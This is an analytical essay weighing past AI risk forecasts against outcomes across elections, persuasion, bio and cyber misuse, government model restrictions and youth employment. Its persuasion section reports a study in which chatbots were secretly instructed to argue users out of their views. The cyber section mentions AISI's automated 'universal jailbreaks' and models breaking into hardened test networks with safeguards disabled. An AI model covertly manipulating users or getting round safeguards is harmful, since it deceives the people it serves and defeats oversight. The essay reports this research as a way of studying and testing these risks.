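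In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

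Other counts were also low. TechInformed reports that the Alan Turing Institute in London found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023. The institute identified only 16 viral cases in the 2024 British, French and EU elections, according to Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*. It found far more in the American campaign but described the volume as "still relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) reports that, according to Meta, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major 2024 elections.

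All these counts probably miss many fakes. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* notes that social media companies have increasingly cut researchers off from their data, and that the press concentrates on fakes of national politicians. Comparisons between kinds of fake are more reliable than totals, because the same people look for both kinds. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an American project that found "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, seven times as often as AI-made content. That ratio may still be somewhat too high, since fact-checkers are most likely to miss the best AI fakes.

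The counts also don't measure whether anyone changed their vote. The evidence on that is mostly indirect. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews decades of research on how hard it is to persuade voters by any means. In one study, more than 1.7 million persuadable Americans saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Simon and Altay argue that attention is the limiting factor. AI makes a false story cheaper to produce, but people still have to see it, and those who look for such stories mostly agree with them already.

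### Did anyone prevent the harm?

Some evidence suggests that precautions helped. In the month before the American election, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the leading candidates, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation*. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), based on interviews in India and Taiwan, found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the Biden call $6 million, which may have discouraged imitators.

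If these precautions had been the main reason for the calm, many fakes should have come through unprotected routes. Anyone refused by Meta could use another image generator, and cheap fakes needed no AI. Many of the 590,000 requests were probably jokes. Prevention may explain why there were fewer deceptive deepfakes, but not why those that got through apparently achieved so little.

The pattern continued in Canada's 2025 election. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found synthetic images on social media, but found that most came from accounts with few followers and reached small audiences. It concluded that the danger comes from a few credible, well-targeted fakes rather than from a large volume of them.

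The warnings may have made it easier to dismiss real images as fake. In 2024, people spread claims that genuine photographs of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake. The Atlantic Council (2024) notes that this happened after months of public warnings about a coming surge of AI deception. Researchers call the advantage that politicians can gain from such doubts the "liar's dividend". The claim about the crowd was easy to refute because thousands of people had seen it, but a recording of a private conversation would have no such witnesses.

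### Laws against election deepfakes

Governments acted before anyone had measured the effects of election deepfakes. South Korea banned deepfakes in campaigning for the 90 days before an election. In February 2024, weeks after the Biden call, the FCC ruled that existing restrictions on artificial voices in phone calls covered voices cloned with AI. Around 20 American states had laws on election deepfakes by the end of the year. California's laws included a ban on distributing certain deceptive election content, but a federal judge blocked most of the ban within weeks because it probably violated free speech rights.

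The FCC's ruling was proportionate because it cost almost nothing, applied to a harm that had just occurred, and restricted very little legitimate speech. The broader deepfake bans are harder to justify, though politicians can easily take credit for them. If cheap fakes are seven times as common as AI-made ones, a law that covers only AI misses seven out of eight fakes. It also leaves satirists worrying that a court won't recognize their work as satire.

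These laws were mostly poorly aimed rather than too strict. A ban on knowingly giving voters a false polling date would protect them whether the message came from an AI system, an actor or a leaflet. Simon and Altay similarly argue that the focus on AI distracts from older threats to elections, such as the intimidation of officials and rules that keep people from voting.

### AI becomes more persuasive than experts

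Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the success of 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability", although it would have been reasonable at the end of that year to conclude that AI's threat to elections had been a false alarm. Research on persuasion has since given their warning some support. The important change has been in how AI persuades people in conversation, which the warnings about fake videos mostly left out.

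In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Earlier research had found no such advantage.

AI is now also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to argue about British policy in text conversations. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a non-political chat. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

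The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information, so it might shrink in a phone call, where a machine can't usefully talk much faster than a person.

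In a further experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children by text.

### Why eight weeks of hidden persuasion did so little

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and other familiar features, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it.

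After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against their user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This continued for eight weeks. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, well within the margin of error. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, detected a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations from the hidden persuasion, compared with 0.36 from the open conversation.

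Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. Four in ten participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But this explains only a factor of about two in the tenfold difference. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is also much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Among people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

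Participants also rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using or recommend it, so a company that tried this would risk losing customers. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect such alterations by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers.

The study may overstate or understate how much chatbots can sway people. Few Americans have firm views on a basic income, so a chatbot would probably be less persuasive about abortion or a presidential candidate. But the instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of just instructing it. Even a 1-point effect could decide a very close election if it were real and one company's chatbot reached most voters.

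The results are more reassuring about chatbot companies than about political campaigns, because a campaign doesn't have to hide its purpose or wait for someone to mention politics. Hackenburg and colleagues note that American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. The effect depends on how many people reply. If one recipient in a hundred has a full conversation and moves by 21 points, the average shift across all recipients is 0.2 points. If one in five does, the average shift is about 4 points, which would decide many elections.

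The original alarm therefore contained two forecasts. The flood of deceptive deepfakes didn't arrive when predicted, and cheap fakes suggest that deepfakes were the wrong mechanism to focus on. The fear that AI would become highly persuasive was early. AI now has that ability, but large-scale harm still depends on voters' willingness to talk to it. For now, a proportionate response would be to audit chatbots for political bias, require campaigns to disclose AI in their messages and track how many people reply. These measures are cheap, and the reply rate would be a useful trigger for stricter rules.

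### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots can mislead voters without anyone intending it. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2024 that chatbots often answered election questions incorrectly, and that people relied on them too much because nobody had made this weakness clear. Late in that year's American campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering such questions. Perplexity, a competitor, kept its chatbot answering them and claimed that it was highly accurate.

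Questions about elections made up only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. But someone who asks where to vote probably intends to act on the answer, so a wrong answer is more harmful than most political content people scroll past.

Nobody had to forecast this hazard, because anyone could check chatbots' answers to election questions. Google and OpenAI responded proportionately in 2024, since refusing to answer or sending voters to the official election website is cheap and quick to introduce. A company that knows its chatbot gets such questions wrong and lets it keep answering is under-reacting, even if few people ask them.

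## Cyberattack and biological misuse: what was forecast and how governments responded

In July 2023, Amodei wrote that within two to three years AI systems might be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" of a large-scale biological attack, meaning the steps that still required rare expertise. That period ended in July 2026. No government or company has publicly reported such an attack, but this doesn't settle whether the forecast was right, because the forecast was conditional and was about what AI would be able to do.

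Amodei wrote in his testimony that the danger would arise "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left out that condition when he spoke at the hearing, according to the quotation in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. Anyone who heard only the spoken version could reasonably take three years without an attack as a refutation, but the written version would also lead one to expect this if the safeguards worked.

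Amodei didn't put a number on the "substantial risk" either. If he meant 30%, his forecast implied that models would most likely still be missing some pieces in 2026.

### What developers and testers found about biology

Well before the forecast's deadline, developers began to act as if it might be right. In May 2025, 22 months after the testimony, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

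A model can do well on written questions without being much help in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain the difference.

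Those percentages amount to about nine successful people in total, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Late-2026 models are also far more capable than those in the trial. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that 2025 models had supplied all the missing pieces. The forecast looks roughly right about when developers would need serious safeguards, but its stronger claim remains unproven.

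It is less clear how well the safeguards would hold against a determined person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied more than 30 of them in fields including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In February 2026 AISI described an automated way to get round the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. It produces "universal jailbreaks", inputs that bypass a model's safeguards on many subjects.

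Openly released models are harder still to protect, and Amodei warned in 2023 that malicious people might repurpose them. In October 2026 AISI examined whether developers could make open protein models (specialised tools for biologists) safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The method was effective and selective, but its effect might not last if someone trained the model further. AISI also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection.

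The lack of attacks is weak evidence about the size of the risk or whether safeguards work. Even if safeguards had failed completely and the chance of a large AI-assisted biological attack had risen to an alarming 2% a year, there would still be a 94% chance of no such attack in three years. For a hazard this rare and severe, governments have to rely on tests of models and safeguards, because they can't learn much from counting attacks until it is far too late.

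### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Amodei also testified that people might misuse AI on a grand scale in cybersecurity. This part of the warning is easier to check, because attackers try to break into networks every day and many victims notice.

Testers noticed that AI cyber capabilities were improving faster before most victims did. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every eight months, which means nearly threefold growth in a year. In February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year. Newer models then exceeded AISI's projections again.

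One of them was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It was also the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. It started Project Glasswing, which gave access to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the recipients as a few major technology companies. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

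Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and that its release hadn't led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an AI research group, found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and that others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

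Epoch AI distinguished between discovering a flaw and exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. On that trend, a model this good would have been expected around November. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, so the model was very probably ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

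The evidence on how well the model finds software flaws is mixed. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain the increase, but so could companies' sudden heavy spending on finding flaws. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated the model on par with elite security researchers. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched.

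Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but that Mythos Preview was better at judging which ones were serious. That saves defenders time because people have to check what the model reports.

Project Glasswing looks proportionate on this evidence. Anthropic could widen access later but could not undo attacks that followed a general release, and the exploitation tests suggest the danger was real. Its main weakness was that the large companies in the programme already had some of the best security teams in the world. A small hospital could benefit only indirectly, by installing the fixes its suppliers produced.

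### The attacks that arrived

Attackers were using AI before Mythos Preview existed. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report* discussed AI cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms in 2025, but its 2026 edition described real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups. AI-enabled attacks rose more broadly later in 2026.

On 24 November the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of these tools was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

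Breach reports rose in Japan at about the same time. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the count doesn't show how many, and a single flaw in widely used software can produce hundreds of reports.

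The NCSC emphasised that the attacks were ordinary. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. But the tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, so attackers could find a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency added that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Most of the tools are also easy to detect, though their makers may make them harder to spot.

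The attacks in the autumn mostly came through flaws that defenders had known about and left open, not the unknown flaws that people had feared after Mythos Preview. In May 2025 the NCSC had written that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, and would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Unlike the warnings about election deepfakes, this forecast was right about the mechanism, and the harm came within the stated period.

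### The December tests

AI models also kept getting better at attacking well-defended networks, although the main evidence so far comes from tests. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike the April network, Zero Energy had strong defences and no route in planted by its designers.

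OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network that AISI had built on all 12 attempts without human help, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it.

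*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Even if a real attack cost a hundred times as much, many criminal groups could afford it.

However, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public couldn't simply repeat the attack. Nobody monitored the network or responded to the attack, as a large company's security team would. The network was also smaller than most, with no real users or cloud services, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI also gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. The results are strong evidence that the models can get through hardened defences once they have a foothold inside a network, but they provide little evidence about whether the models could stay hidden from an alert defender.

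AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because more time, more money or a skilled human partner could improve them. The NCSC responded the same day, writing in a post that the progress of leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" (NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026)).

### How much warning defenders had

How much warning defenders had before September depends on which warning counts as the first clear one.

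| Warning | Date | Approximate time before the rise in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's Senate testimony | July 2023 | 3 years |
| NCSC forecast for the period to 2027 | May 2025 | 16 months |
| AISI's faster estimate of AI cyber progress | February 2026 | 7 months |
| Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | April 2026 | 5 months |
| Alert from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance | June 2026 | 3 months |

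In the last and bluntest of these statements, the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said of AI's effect on cybersecurity that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey had also ranked cyber insecurity 6th among the world's risks over two years, but companies could not tell from that ranking when to act.

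Organisations can install updates, require a second login check and close forgotten accounts in five months, but a water company needs far longer to replace ageing control systems. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and such underinvestment builds up over a decade or more. Even the May 2025 warning may have come too late for these organisations to fully repair their systems.

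The arrival date hardly mattered for the basic measures, though. Updates and login checks were already worthwhile because they stopped human attackers, so the cost of being early in the readiness formula was zero or less. An organisation that suffered a preventable break-in in October had done too little about the hazard it faced in 2020, and a better forecast of AI's abilities would probably not have changed its behaviour.

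Software makers did more in response to the warning. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But those fixes protect only the customers who install them. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* describes the NCSC's advice to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Organisations with one overworked technician will find that advice hardest to follow.

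Official confirmation that AI-assisted attacks had risen was slow. On 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the large number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Both statements can be true, since the autumn attacks mostly used old weaknesses. An organisation that waited for the NCSC to confirm the rise would still have started responding more than two months late, and would then have needed time to put its response in place.

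Restricting a model gives defenders time only until attackers can get a similar one. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. A lag of four to seven months, counted from April, suggests that open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November, but AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

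If the same lag holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, attackers would have an open model of similar ability between March and June 2027. This estimate roughly extrapolates from a small number of models. But those dates are much earlier than the end of the two-year period in which the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure, and a power company would be unwise to plan for the later date.

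### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government had as much warning as anyone, but it took all its main actions within one month. On 2 June 2026, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order also set up a clearing house where companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws.

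Both arrangements were voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president had little choice, because mandatory licensing would have needed support from an existing law or a new one from Congress.

A week after the order, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of the same model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

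Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### Was the order an over-reaction?

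Critics objected to both the restriction and the way the government imposed it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the argument that the order amounted to the worst kind of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came only after the model's release. On this view, the government may not have been very worried about the model. It had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year, after the company insisted on limits to the military use of Claude.

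That suspicion is reasonable but hard to confirm, and later events weaken it somewhat. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. If the government had wanted only to punish Anthropic, it would have had no reason to put similar pressure on a competitor.

*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis company RANE, raises an economic objection to such limits, arguing that they threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A customer in Germany who loses a service overnight, with no explanation or return date, has reason to look for a supplier outside the United States. The shutdown probably also interrupted some of the security work that the government wanted to encourage, since defenders were customers too.

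The order was also poorly targeted. Its terms allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian hospital's security team from using it. American criminals lost access only because Anthropic chose to switch off the models for everyone.

The first argument for the order is that there was evidence of a real danger. Epoch AI wrote on 11 June, the day before the order, that the Mythos models' cyber abilities weren't just hype. It expected that if these abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix security flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Fable 5 had safeguards, but the government had had little time to find out how well they worked.

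Waiting could also have been harder to reverse, since the government restored access within weeks but couldn't have undone an attack on a hospital. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the controls ended after Anthropic added safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards could be improved, but not that improving them required a shutdown. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but objected to how it had done so.

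The government cited only general security concerns for the order, so how much harm it prevented is unknown. The order can't have made much difference to the autumn attacks, which relied heavily on open models and on weaknesses that were already common. Its largest benefit would have been preventing misuse of Fable 5 during those 19 days, but how much misuse it prevented depends on how easily people could bypass the original safeguards.

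A short pause to test the safeguards was defensible, but a worldwide shutdown based on nationality probably did more harm than necessary. A better first step would have been to limit the models to vetted organisations in the United States and allied countries while testers examined them. The government moved towards this approach within two weeks by letting trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 and asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Project Glasswing had shown in April that such an arrangement was practical.

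### Whether late preparation led to the abrupt response

Amodei had called for the missing measures three years earlier, recommending that new models be required to pass safety tests before release and that Congress fund the government's standards institute to improve the tests. He added that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, agreed that Congress had to act. Leading AI companies had just promised the White House that they would allow outside testing, but Blumenthal called the promises "unspecific and unenforceable", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). The Trump administration later rescinded Biden-era requirements and argued that excessive rules would slow innovation, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*. Federal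 testing before release was still voluntary when Fable 5 came out.

This delay plausibly contributed to the shutdown. Trump signed the executive order eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview and seven days before Anthropic launched Fable 5. Even if Anthropic had handed over the model on the day of the signing, the government couldn't have had it for the full 30 days before the launch. Officials who became worried after the launch had no agreed test for judging the model and no graded set of restrictions to apply. Export controls were available immediately, but they are designed to keep technology away from foreigners, which explains the odd form of the ban.

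Government testers in the United States had worked with AISI on evaluations since 2024, but the country had no rule, settled in advance, for what would happen after a worrying result. Companies use capability thresholds in their policies for this purpose. Qiao and colleagues recommend that developers and governments set such thresholds before deployment, along with ways to limit a system's functions or return to an earlier version. These options let a government respond to a doubtful result without having to choose between full access and none.

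Better preparation might not have prevented the shutdown. If the dispute with Anthropic was the real motive, officials could have ignored a testing framework or used it as a pretext. One case also can't show how often late preparation leads to abrupt action. The British government, which had published test results since 2024, responded to the same advances mainly with warnings and advice, but it had fewer ways to intervene because the leading developers are American.

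Companies handled the next large advance in a more orderly way. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework, and increased its safeguard testing accordingly. At launch, it limited the less restricted version to approved security specialists. AISI had tested the model before release, so defenders got the December results within weeks of the launch.

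American rules remain much less clear. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the "voluntary" order was in practice a licensing system from the start. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Some secrecy about the tests is sensible, because developers could train their models to pass them. But the government could publish which results lead to a restriction, how long it lasts and what a company has to do to end it. Without that information, a hospital or bank that depends on an American model has little way to prepare for another sudden withdrawal.

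## Job loss and loss of control: when experts disagree about the horizon

Few experts now doubt that AI-assisted cyberattacks are happening. Experts still disagree about whether AI is already taking jobs from young people, and about whether humanity will lose control of AI in three years, in twenty or never. A government can't settle either dispute, but it can consider how much harm waiting for better evidence might do. It could repair part of the damage from job losses later, but it might not be able to do so after a loss of control.

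### Young workers in exposed jobs

The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, found that people aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than in June 2022. According to IANS's *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026), 268,000 of the lost jobs, or 94%, were in industries highly exposed to AI, such as programming, publishing and professional services. People in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs over the same period, 173,000 of them in exposed industries.

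These figures can't isolate AI's effect. Oh Samil, the bank's head of employment research, attributed part of the decline to a shrinking young population when presenting an earlier version of the study, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder... 200,000 Jobs Lost Over Three Years*. Ageing also adds workers to the fifties age group without any new hiring. But a shrinking population doesn't easily explain why nearly all the lost jobs were in exposed industries.

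The decline in youth employment in Korea also began too early for AI to have started it, even if AI made it worse later. July 2026 was the 45th month in a row in which fewer young Koreans had jobs than a year earlier, according to Financial News' *Employment Rose by More Than 100,000* (2026), so the decline began in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month.

Other official figures also seem to fit poorly with the bank's 94% figure for the whole four years. The Korea Times (2026) reports that more than half of the jobs young people lost in the year to July were in exposed industries, whereas losses in previous years came mainly from manufacturing and in-person services. The bank relied heavily on pension records, which may cover different workers from the national employment figures.

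American payroll records show a similar pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the pattern remains after controlling for interest rates and remote work, and after excluding the technology industry.

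A 19% gap can arise without one young worker in five losing a job. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses a government household survey to compare July 2025 to September 2026 with most of 2022. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds rose by about 0.2% in exposed occupations and 7.9% in others, a difference of 7.7 points. Among 30-to-49-year-olds, it rose by 8.6% in exposed occupations and 3.6% in others, a difference of 5 points in the opposite direction. Together these differences make a gap of 12.7 points, although the number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed. The share of all 22-to-25-year-olds with a job also barely moved, from 72.3% to 72.0%.

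Meng and Chen then looked for the same pattern in earlier periods, using employment records from 21 states. The table shows employment changes in log points, which are close to percentages when the changes are small.

| Group | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
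| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Gap for young workers in exposed industries | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

Gaps of about the same size opened twice before generative AI existed, so a gap alone doesn't prove that AI caused it. But both earlier gaps followed recessions, and this one did not. In periods without a downturn, the gap normally stayed between −8.4 and +8.3 points. Young workers in these industries have fared about as badly as they would in a recession, while older workers there have kept their jobs.

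Company-level studies have found mixed effects of AI adoption on junior hiring. Meng and Chen cite American research that found companies slowed junior hiring after adopting AI, and a Danish study that found no decline in early-career employment linked to adoption. They also cite evidence that companies using Copilot, an AI coding tool, hired more beginners as software engineers. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found higher earnings in exposed occupations and little or no effect on unemployment, though it came out before much of the recent widening in the American gap.

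The evidence suggests that young people in at least two countries are finding it harder to get jobs that are exposed to AI. AI is a plausible cause, but nobody has reliably measured how much it contributes.

### A hazard without a starting date

Job loss of this kind is a gradual hazard. Each month looks much like the one before, so a labour minister who wants to act "when it starts" will have trouble telling when that is. A company that doesn't replace a departing junior employee issues no redundancy notice, and the person it would have hired never learns that the job existed.

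Separating a small change from statistical noise also takes time. In the household survey, the average gap from November 2022 to June 2025 was 1.8 points, well within the margin of error. Meng and Chen calculate that the gap would have had to be about 11 points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A ministry relying on that survey could therefore have missed a real gap of 5 or even 8 points for two and a half years.

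The choice of method can still change when job loss appears to begin. When each combination of occupation, state and month counts equally, the later gap in the household survey shrinks from 12.7 points to 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the employment records, the gap stays large with either method. Officials can therefore cite whichever calculation supports their preference to act or delay.

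RAND's advice to tie labour policy to measured effects therefore works only if a government decides beforehand which effect to measure. Besides the hiring of young workers, it could track whether the gap spreads to older workers. In the household survey, the gap is 12.9 points at ages 22 to 25, 8.4 points at 26 to 29 and close to zero at 30 to 34. If it spread to workers in their early thirties, the harm would no longer be confined to those starting their careers.

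### Which losses a government can repair later

Lost income is the easiest loss to repair. A government that recognises the problem two years late can still pay benefits, forgive student debt or subsidise jobs. It will have left people in hardship in the meantime, but money can make up for much of that.

Lost experience is harder to replace. Meng and Chen point out that entry jobs give people training and a route to promotion as well as pay. A programmer who would have started in 2023 and is still working in a café in 2027 has missed four years of learning from colleagues. Employers lose too. A company that wants engineers with ten years' experience in 2036 needs someone to have hired them in 2026, because no training programme can supply that experience in one year.

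Nobody yet knows how large this lasting loss is, since Meng and Chen observe neither training nor later careers. Still, for some measures it makes little sense to wait for proof that AI is the cause. A subsidy for employers who hire and train beginners would help young people whether they were shut out by AI, high interest rates or a weak software market. Its main cost would be paying companies for people they would have hired anyway. A government could start small in the most affected occupations, compare them with others and expand the subsidy if it worked.

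The cause does matter for larger changes. Moving thousands of students out of programming degrees would be a mistake if hiring recovered with the economy, or if AI tools eventually created more junior jobs, as the Copilot evidence suggests they might. A tax on automation would be hard to justify if something else had caused the fall in hiring. Governments have good reason to wait for better evidence before taking such steps, and they could get it sooner by linking companies' records of hiring and departures to the dates they adopted AI.

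### Christiano: slowing down gets harder later

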